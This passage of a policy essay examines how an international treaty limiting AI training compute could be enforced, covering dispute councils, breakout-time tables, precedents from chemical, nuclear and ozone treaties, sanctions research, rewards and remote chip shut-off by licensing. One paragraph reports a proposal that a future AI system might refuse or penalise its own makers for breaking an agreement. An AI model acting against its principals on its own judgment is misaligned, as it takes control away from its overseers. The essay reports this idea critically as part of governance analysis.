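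Under the MIRI draft, finding an undeclared cluster of chips large enough to require declaration is enough to establish a violation, whatever its owner used it for. Members would also presume that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. Disputes about declared data centres would be harder to settle, because the Council might have to decide whether a failed check came from cheating or from a faulty chip.

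### A council of two

The Council decides unanimously and starts with only two members, China and the United States, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. If the accused state allowed the inspection, it could still object to particular inspectors, because both sides must approve the team, and it could later veto the ruling.

The procedure is weakest against the two powers themselves, which are the states most able to build superintelligence. If a site were in any other country, the two could agree and act quickly, unless one of them wanted to protect an ally.

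Barring the accused from voting would not fix a two-member council, because the accuser would be the only judge. Adding members would not help either if decisions still required consensus, because each new member would have a veto. The fifteen-member council in the book's earlier treaty would at least have left fourteen judges if the accused could not vote.

The draft also caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country. A cap limits harassment when states can inspect each other by right, but the United States and China can already veto unwanted inspections, so the cap mainly protects other countries. The draft could instead let the United States and China each carry out some of those twenty inspections without the other's consent, and keep the consensus rule for deciding whether a state has broken the agreement.

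Gathering evidence is also difficult because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both powers. An informant's report about a Chinese site would therefore go to Chinese officials. The draft protects informants' identities, but the details of a report can reveal who wrote it. American agencies might withhold their best evidence, which would leave the Council with less to judge.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run their own verification efforts and draw their own conclusions. Any member with "credible evidence" may take Protective Actions without the Council's approval. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but either power could veto a finding against itself. The deadlines are short in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before acting. A veto would stop an inspection, but it would increase suspicion and leave the accuser free to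 act alone.

### The clock and the training run

Whether six days is fast enough depends on the breakout time, which depends on how many chips the violator has. The table assumes that the accusation arrives on the first day of training, which favors the inspectors, and that each H100 sustains half its rated speed.

| H100s in use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP performed by the end of day six | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
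|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 100 days | 6 × 10²² | About 140 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 months |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 12 days |

The 230-chip run would be 6% complete when inspectors arrived, and even an accusation in the third month would leave time to stop it. A 10,000-chip run would be about two-thirds complete when the acknowledgement was due, and it would finish before the explanation was due.

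Dozens of existing models took more compute to train than MIRI's limit allows, so crossing the limit is not in itself the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. With current methods, someone with 10,000 hidden chips would still need about three years to match Grok 4. The procedure could therefore be too slow to prevent a violation but fast enough to prevent a dangerous model.

In the last row, a government expels the inspectors and openly puts a million chips from its declared data centres on one job. China may have about two million H100-equivalents, so it could try this if it could connect enough of them. The other members would know what had happened without an inspection and would have days to respond. Scher and colleagues discuss scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people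 could no longer use existing AI models.

### How other treaties decide

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections hard to block. Under Article IX, members should first try to clear up doubts by talking, but any member may demand a challenge inspection in another's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council votes against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies of security agreements, that the accused may not refuse the inspection.

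No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. In the first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, still prepares for such inspections, and its staff sent member states an *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

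States' reluctance to accuse one another is probably political. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it. The inspectorate cannot make up for this reluctance, because the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let its staff start an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) reminded its Council.

A separate team investigated Syria's case and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Council took up the finding in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks. Syria then had 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind them. That deadline alone was almost as long as the 230-chip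 training run. Syria missed it, and the member states suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never used before. According to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), Syria became less cooperative as a result.

The International Atomic Energy Agency separates finding the facts from deciding what to do about them. Its inspectors report to a Board of 35 states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22. No state has a veto on the Board, which can refer a violator to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can order sanctions, as it did against Iran, or military action. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so a referral against either would fail. A state can also refuse inspection or withdraw from the agreement. In 1993, after receiving intelligence about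 undeclared plutonium, the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI's two-member council most resembles the commissions that managed the American-Russian START treaties. Diplomats, officers and technical experts from both sides met in private and decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that the commission for the first treaty settled the disputes that arose under it. The New START commission stopped meeting after October 2021. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The two-party commission could resolve disagreements only while both governments wanted the treaty to work.

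| Agreement | Who can start a short-notice inspection | Who rules on a violation | What the accused can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The Council, by consensus | The Council, by consensus | Both, if it sits on the Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member, unless three-quarters of the Council objects | The member states | Neither, by its own vote |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The agency | The agency's Board, which can refer the case to the Security Council | Security Council action, if it has a veto there |
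| START I | Either side, within agreed limits | A joint commission, by consensus | The ruling |

START inspections also had a diplomatic advantage because many were routine, so a country could request one without accusing the other of a violation. If the United States and China each had a yearly allowance of inspections and normally used all of it, they would probably be less reluctant to request them than governments have been to request chemical weapons inspections.

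### False alarms and missed violations

Any way of judging a suspected violation can raise a false alarm or miss a real violation. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years under a treaty with no inspections, until defectors exposed it. Stricter monitoring would catch more such programmes, but it would also lead to more false accusations.

False alarms become a serious problem when violations are rare. Take 1,000 large data centres, one of which hides a forbidden training run. Suppose that a test catches 90% of hidden runs and wrongly flags only 2% of innocent sites. It will flag about 20 innocent sites and probably the guilty one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

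(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

About 22 out of 23 alarms are therefore false, even though the test seems accurate. If nobody is cheating, all of them are.

If inspectors added a second, independent test with the same error rates and pursued only sites that failed both, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 67%. But the chance of missing the site breaking the agreement would also rise, from 10% to 19%. The tests may not be independent, since a cryptocurrency mine can look suspicious in both heat-sensor readings and electricity records.

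How much evidence is enough depends on what each mistake costs. If F is the cost of acting against an innocent state and M is the cost of ignoring a guilty one, a government should act when the chance of guilt exceeds:

F / (F + M)

A government that thinks a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation should act only when a violation is more likely than not. A government that fears extinction and thinks a missed violation is a hundred times worse should act when the probability is about 1%, so a single alarm in the example would be enough. These two Council members could agree on all the facts and still vote differently because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

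Inspections make this disagreement easier to manage because they do much less harm than sanctions or an attack. Even a government that doubts the danger might accept an inspection when it sees a 4% chance of a violation. The MIRI draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Actions, but it does not define either phrase or specify how certain the Council must be when it rules. Negotiators should set a much higher standard of evidence for using force than for an inspection.

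### Three inspections or seven

Governments faced the same trade-off when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the doubtful sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

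Both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not from seismologists. Soviet officials had to weigh that uncertainty against the risk of espionage. In the data-centre example, with 20 false alarms and one real violation, inspectors who chose sites at random would find the violation 14% of the time with three visits and 33% of the time with seven. Their odds would improve if they started with the most suspicious sites. MIRI's allowance of twenty visits would cover all but one of the 21 sites if they were all in one country and the Council approved every request.

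Better detection technology might not end arguments over whether a state has broken the agreement. Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. More powerful analysis would catch more violations, but it would also let inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state would then want to restrict access, which would bring back some of the uncertainty and could give domestic opponents of the treaty a reason to demand still more proof. Daley proposes that the two governments agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be, so that they would not have to invent the rules during a crisis.

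### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A offers much less here than the MIRI draft. A critic objected in an online review that the plan explains in detail how each power could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before destroying it. In the plan's scenario, a training practice is allowed unless a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. The critic called this brute force with better information, and contrasted it with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce results that differ from what the balance of power alone would dictate.

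The critic also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Leaders might therefore refuse to sign because they expect the other side to destroy their data centres by mistake or for some unrelated reason.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the right choice. They would welcome a better proposal and might work on one later. They thought open research combined with mutually assured compute destruction would be better than the current situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make the deal harder to adopt.

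The critic has the stronger argument, since a government would want to know how disputes end before it let a rival have power over its economy. But the World Trade Organization is a less encouraging example than it sounds. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since late 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The critic also suspects that no tie-breaking rule would be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. The MIRI draft avoids that problem only by giving both governments a veto.

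A serious dispute between the two powers would therefore probably end in direct negotiation under either design. Agreed steps could still give the negotiators an inspector's report to discuss and a few days in which neither side was supposed to attack.

Independent auditors could supply some of those facts. In November 2026, Martin and Kelly published a two-part case for cooperation in the law and security journal Just Security. The first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, proposes an institutional model based on limits that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. An auditor's report would not remove either government's veto, but it would make a veto harder to justify to other countries.

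If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, the greater danger is that one side wrongly concludes that the other is cheating, and an innocent state has good reason to let auditors clear it quickly. Daley only assumes that the two countries share an interest in monitoring. He warns that a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting advantage, which would leave the leading country little reason to accept monitoring.

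## Sanctions, trade exclusion and rewards

Once governments believe a state has broken the agreement, they have to get it to stop. They have many options short of force, but most would hurt small countries far more than China or the United States.

### From censure to secondary sanctions

The mildest penalty is public censure, in which the Executive Council or a group of members announces what the state has done. Members can also demand extra inspectors and cameras, or refuse visas to the state's officials, executives and researchers. A harsher step is to cut the state off from new chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud services, which let customers use chips in someone else's data centre. In a post about countries that stay outside the treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds bans on importing AI services from those countries and limits on the raw materials their AI industries need.

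Financial sanctions freeze a state's foreign assets and stop its banks from making payments abroad. Secondary sanctions penalize outsiders who keep trading with that state. Eric Lorber describes how they worked against Iran in a reply to the economist Hufbauer's 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*. The US Treasury told European and Asian companies that they could do business in American financial markets or in Iran, but not both, and many left Iran.

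The costs in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Penalty | Small state that rents its compute | Middle power with its own AI industry | United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public censure | Some goodwill and perhaps aid | Strained alliances | Embarrassment |
| Extra monitoring | Very little, as it has few sites | Delays and some trade secrets | Possible exposure of military and commercial secrets |
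| Visa bans | Access to foreign universities and meetings | Foreign staff and customers | Inconvenience, and some lost talent |
| Loss of chips, tools and cloud access | Nearly all its AI work, within hours | Growth, and later its existing chips as they wear out | Years of slower growth |
| Financial sanctions | Possible banking crisis | Probable recession | Very large losses, which the senders would share |
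| Secondary sanctions | Near-total isolation | Most of its remaining trade | Uncertain, since many countries would refuse to take part |

Middle powers differ a great deal in how easily a coalition could exclude them from trade. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so a coalition that cut off either country would damage its own chip supply.

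The United States and China together have most of the world's AI compute, and each can retaliate against the other's sanctions. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with high tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Within about a month both governments agreed to cut the tariffs sharply. This suggests that neither country can easily keep up severe pressure on the other, though governments might accept more economic harm over a danger they took seriously than they did in this trade dispute.

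### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer and his colleagues counted 224 attempts to use sanctions for a foreign-policy goal between 1914 and 2014, and judged 76 of them (34%) successful. They used a generous standard, counting an attempt as a success if the government imposing the sanctions achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions contributed substantially.

| Kind of case | Success rate |
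|---|---|
| Modest goals, such as freeing a prisoner, 1970–2014 | 46% |
| Major goals, such as weakening an army or stopping a war, 1970–2014 | 28% |
| Friendly relations beforehand | 46% |
| Hostile relations beforehand | 18% |
| Target is a democracy | 47% |
| Target is an autocracy | 27% |
| United States acting alone, 1914–1969 | 53% |
| United States acting alone, 1970–2014 | 20% |

(For major goals, Hufbauer's text says 22%, but his counts of 15 successes and 38 failures make it 28%.)

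An attempt to stop a rival's AI programme would probably fall into several of the categories where sanctions have worked least often. Hufbauer also notes that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have not given way to Western sanctions.

The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) pointed out that optimists and sceptics cite the same success rate. The best-known sceptic, the political scientist Robert Pape, re-examined an earlier version of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, or 4% of all the cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. He judged that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, and that in eight more the target had never made the concessions demanded.

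Pape and Hufbauer ask partly different questions. Hufbauer asks whether sanctions helped, and Pape asks whether they worked without force, which is the more important question for a treaty meant to avoid war. Their conclusions are still close, since Hufbauer writes that sanctions seldom achieve major goals without the use or threat of force.

However, both counts consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed. They may miss cases in which a country gives in to a threat or never starts the forbidden project. A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, therefore also includes threats, and covers about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005. Researchers who take threats into account find that targets often give in at the threat stage.

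Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found the same pattern in nuclear policy. He used worldwide country data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. Since then, the threat has deterred states that depend on the United States for trade or protection from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions have not halted programmes already under way. Only isolated regimes still started them, and sanctions on those regimes usually failed.

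Most countries depend on the United States or China for chips and trade, so judging by Miller's evidence, an early threat of sanctions would probably keep them from starting a forbidden AI project. His findings are much less reassuring about the United States and China, which depend on each other but not on any stronger state.

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller later set out three conditions for deterrence. The threat must be believable, the penalty must outweigh the benefit of the weapon, and the state must believe it can avoid the penalty by complying. He thinks governments often forget the last condition.

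### Iran and the penalty no veto could block

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. Lorber credits the sanctions, along with sabotage and cyberattacks, with getting Iran to negotiate. Even with the sabotage and cyberattacks, the deal came nine years after the IAEA's report to the Council.

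The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal knew that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, so they designed a procedure, known as snapback, that a veto could not block. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains that when a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. If it failed to, or if a permanent member vetoed the resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

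The United States was the first to leave the Iran nuclear deal, in 2018, and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran was still complying at first, according to IAEA reports. Iran later resumed forbidden work, and by June 2025 it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

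In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. Only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions relief in place, short of the nine votes needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. In response, Iran said it would suspend its arrangement to restart cooperation with the IAEA, made less than three weeks earlier.

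The procedure could restore the sanctions in law, but it could not make other countries apply them. China and Russia reject the legitimacy of the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions and have effectively blocked its work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and the war lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. A memorandum in June gave the United States and Iran 60 days to reach an agreement on the nuclear programme and the sanctions, but they missed the deadline. In September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with China and Russia voting against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act.

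Inspectors have not entered Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes that month destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that the highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, either power can veto a penalty against itself. A compute treaty could instead copy snapback, so that penalties listed in the treaty would start a fixed time after an accusation unless both powers agreed to stop them. Either power could then punish the other over a false accusation, so negotiators would probably want to require an inspector's report first.

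It is harder to make a promise of relief believable. In June the United States waived oil sanctions on Iran for 60 days, according to the Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026). Lasting relief from UN sanctions would depend on a deeply divided Security Council, as Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) points out. On 6 December, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister as saying his country does not trust the United States. He wants the United States to meet seven demands or take confidence-building steps first. Because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even a government that wanted a new deal would have reason to ask for that.

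### North Korea

North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 deal with the United States. Miller, writing for CNAS, says Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, including sanctions relief. North Korea then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the United States abandoned the deal.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days later. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and had limited its oil imports. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. According to an ISSF roundtable on a later book by Miller, most nuclear experts thought by 2018 that it was too late to persuade the country to disarm.

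North Korea is the kind of isolated state that Miller expects to ignore sanctions. It trades little, its rulers can shift the hardship onto ordinary people, and China has kept it supplied. The heaviest sanctions also came after its first nuclear test, when it already had the weapon it wanted. A state that had finished training a forbidden model would be in a similar position, though unlike a bomb, the model could be copied for free.

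The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as an example of how a coalition could deal with states that defy it. Sanctions alone would be a poor model, given their results in those countries. But North Korea cannot make advanced AI chips, so a coalition that included China could deny it the means to cheat on a large scale without having to change its rulers' minds. Nuclear weapons did not offer the same opportunity, because North Korea mines its own uranium. Smugglers would still get some chips through, though probably fewer than under American export controls.

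### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relied on trade restrictions from the beginning. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict trade in products that contained the chemicals. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to help those countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

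The largest known case of cheating involved CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. All countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam companies that admitted using the gas.

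The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. No country had imposed sanctions on China or threatened military force.

The case went well partly because private companies, not the government, had broken the rules. They had done so to save money, substitutes were available, and China lost little by stopping them. A compute treaty could deal with a chip smuggler or a reckless company in much the same way, by giving the host government evidence and time to act on it. This approach would be less likely to work against a secret state project, because the government itself would be breaking the rules.

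Unlike the results of a training run, CFC-11 also drifts across borders, where other countries' instruments can detect it. Even so, the cheating went on for about six years before it was stopped. In that time, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform nearly 10²⁷ operations.

### When a threat is enough

A threat of sanctions deters a state that weighs costs and benefits if:

p × q × C > G

Here p is the chance that others detect the violation, q is the chance that they then carry out the threat, C is the cost of the penalty to the violator, and G is what the violator expects to gain. The numbers below are invented.

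| Situation | p | q | C | Expected penalty | G | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power wants a better commercial model | 0.6 | 0.5 | $50 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| The same state has a powerful friend that will probably block sanctions | 0.6 | 0.3 | $50 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion | No |
| The same state has no such friend but hides its chips better | 0.3 | 0.5 | $50 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | No |
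| Great power wants a decisive lead | 0.6 | 0.5 | $5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion | No |

Governments could restore deterrence in the second and third rows by improving detection, staying united or raising the penalty. For example, a penalty of $60 billion would be enough to deter the middle power with the powerful friend.

The last row assumes that a leader sees a 10% chance of winning an advantage worth $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world's yearly economic output. To deter that leader, the penalty would have to exceed $10 trillion ÷ 0.3, or about $33 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy. No coalition could impose that on China or the United States without ruining itself.

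Sanctions may deter less than they appear to, because a state with a decisive lead in AI could make the others lift them. It would then bear the penalty only if its project failed.

Leaders' beliefs about superintelligence matter more than the size of the sanctions. Leaders who think it would kill everyone, including themselves, expect to lose by building it and need no deterring. Economic penalties will probably not stop those who think it would make them unbeatable. The hardest case may be a government that accepts the danger in general but trusts its own scientists to avoid it.

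Other states can also reduce the expected gain by making the project likely to fail. Suppose inspections and chip controls leave the great power only a 5% chance of finishing its training run. Its expected gain falls from $10 trillion to $500 billion, and the expected penalty of $1.5 trillion is three times the amount needed to deter it. Cutting off chips is therefore more useful than most sanctions of similar cost, because it makes the violator poorer and also reduces the chance that the training run succeeds.

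*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that a future AI system could itself punish even a state that succeeded in building it in breach of an agreement. Companies and governments would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. The system would know of this agreement from its training data and, if it shared broadly human values, might refuse to reward its makers or might penalise them.

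This would deter a leader who expected the system to be friendly and fair, but not one who expected it simply to obey. Manheim replies that even its makers could not trust a system with no regard for promises, and claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least a little. The agreement would require almost nothing to adopt, but nobody can test whether a superintelligence would behave this way, so other governments could hardly rely on it.

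### Sanctions are slower than training

In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5 years. 10,000 hidden H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in a little over three years, and 100,000 could match it in under four months. Even snapback, which is fast by diplomatic standards, takes 30 days, enough time for 100,000 H100s to complete about a quarter of that compute.

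Governments can impose some sanctions quickly. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but the war continued for years.

An embargo on new chips also takes time to have an effect. At the failure rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3.1, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 5,500 failures during a four-month run. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, the cluster would still have more than 94% of its chips at the end. Cutting off rented compute is faster, because a cloud provider can close an account in minutes, but that would stop only a state that trains on rented chips.

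Hufbauer advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adjust and to rally its public. Sanctions that achieved a major goal cost the target nearly ten times as much as those that failed. MIRI's draft would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate from there. This gives a wrongly suspected state time to clear itself, but it may also let a state that is breaking the limit finish the prohibited training.

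Members could reduce this problem by starting with penalties that are easy to undo. They could suspend chip deliveries and cloud access for a few weeks after an accusation backed by some evidence, then impose full financial sanctions on the basis of an inspector's report. If most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 data centres, the first step should be mild enough that states will accept it several times without leaving the treaty.

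Agreeing on the financial sanctions in advance would also help. Hufbauer finds that sanctions are no more likely to succeed when a larger coalition imposes them, partly because its members weaken the measures to reach agreement. Members would have less room to bargain over the penalties if the treaty already listed them, although each government would still have to enforce them against its own banks and exporters.

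### Rewards for keeping the agreement

The threat of losing a benefit is more effective if a state already has it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members receive access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses of AI. Poorer countries would also get technical help and have part of their monitoring paid for by richer ones. Wasil and colleagues point to precedents in the IAEA, which helps its members use nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons inspectorate, which supports the peaceful use of chemistry.

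A generous offer of computing capacity need not be very expensive. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. Offering that much capacity to each of fifty countries would take $16 billion of chips, or about 2.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, plus the cost of buildings and electricity. The chips could stay in monitored data centres, so they would not help anyone break the limit. If a recipient cheated, the coalition could withdraw its access the same day.

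Recipients would see that a hospital system or tax office running on the coalition's chips would depend on the goodwill of Washington and Beijing, which might threaten to cut it off over an unrelated quarrel. Countries would value the offer of access more if the treaty allowed a cut-off only for violations of the compute limit, and if several members hosted the chips.

Some proposals could reward members with better AI as well as more compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several that would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above a certain threshold. If only members could use those models, each new one would give them another reason to stay. Members of Plan A could receive a similar benefit as its ceiling on AI ability rises. The benefit would be smaller under MIRI's draft, which would stop progress in general-purpose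 AI, so members would be sharing existing models that outsiders might already have downloaded.

Rewards, like sanctions relief, fail if the government that promised them changes its mind. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. Miller, writing for CNAS, recommends involving Congress in such deals from the start, so that later politicians are less likely to undo them. He also suggests using government export credits to make sure the benefits arrive promptly, and keeping nuclear agreements separate from other disputes. A compute treaty could go further and deliver part of the reward first, for example by opening the shared clusters before a country hands over its own chips.

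The United States and China have little need for anyone else's spare compute. Each can mainly offer the other limits on its own AI training, which are valuable only to a government whose fear of the race outweighs its hope of winning.

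## Remote shut-off, and the threat of force that remains

Sanctions are slow partly because banks, exporters and customs officers in many countries have to carry them out. Engineers could instead design chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Whoever grants that permission could penalise a violator by not renewing it.

### One permission cycle

This idea is called offline licensing because a chip can check its permission without a live connection to the issuer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.

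The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator. If the regulator approves, it returns a licence, a small file that names the chip, has its own serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations). The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can be used to check the signature but not to forge one.

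When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks for a licence in its memory. The licence must name this chip, have a higher serial number than any the chip has used, allow a plausible number of cycles and carry a genuine signature. The chip then records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowed cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and resumes only if it finds another licence.

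Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about six days, so a cheat could keep working for days after the regulator stopped issuing licences. The table shows how much computation declared chips could still do on one full licence, running at half their rated speed.

| Length of licence | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
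| One day | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| One hour | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A million chips running for a week could supply more than half the compute used to train Grok 4, so a shut-off meant to stop a great power would need licences that expire within a day. But a chip needs tamper-resistant memory to record each licence it has used, and Petrie thinks this memory may hold only tens or hundreds of entries. If it held 200, it would fill up in nearly four years with weekly licences, or in just over eight days with hourly ones. For short licences, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a random number and wait for the regulator to sign it. Nobody could reuse an old signature, so the chip would not need to record past licences, but its owner would need a dependable connection to the regulator.

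The owner could also save up unused licences before breaking the agreement. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that regulators demand a signed report from each chip showing that it has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

The meter counts all work alike, so withholding licences would stop a hospital's chatbot along with a forbidden training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would count FLOP instead of cycles, and they mention a severe slowdown as an alternative to a complete stop. A slowdown might keep essential services running while making a large training run impractical.

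### What exists today

| Part of the system | State |
|---|---|
| Firmware that only the manufacturer can sign, with protection against reinstalling old versions | Already in the H100, according to Nvidia's documentation |
| Licence check and usage meter in firmware | Published design |
| Metering and off-switches built into the hardware | Research and development |
| Licences that two rival governments must both sign | Proposal |

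In April 2024, Petrie estimated that engineers could build a firmware prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six. He estimated that chips with the safeguards built into their hardware would take two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms and still placed hardware off-switches and on-chip metering in research and development. It found that the mechanisms closest to use mostly help with monitoring and administration, while those a treaty needs most are further off.

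Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. It then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had software that got around the limit on the others. Petrie's lock would be simpler because it would not have to recognise a particular kind of work, but a national intelligence service could be among those trying to break it.

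Firmware also cannot protect a chip from someone who opens it up and tampers with the wires to the meter. Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The cost and difficulty would probably stop a smuggler, but a government could afford the equipment and practise for years.

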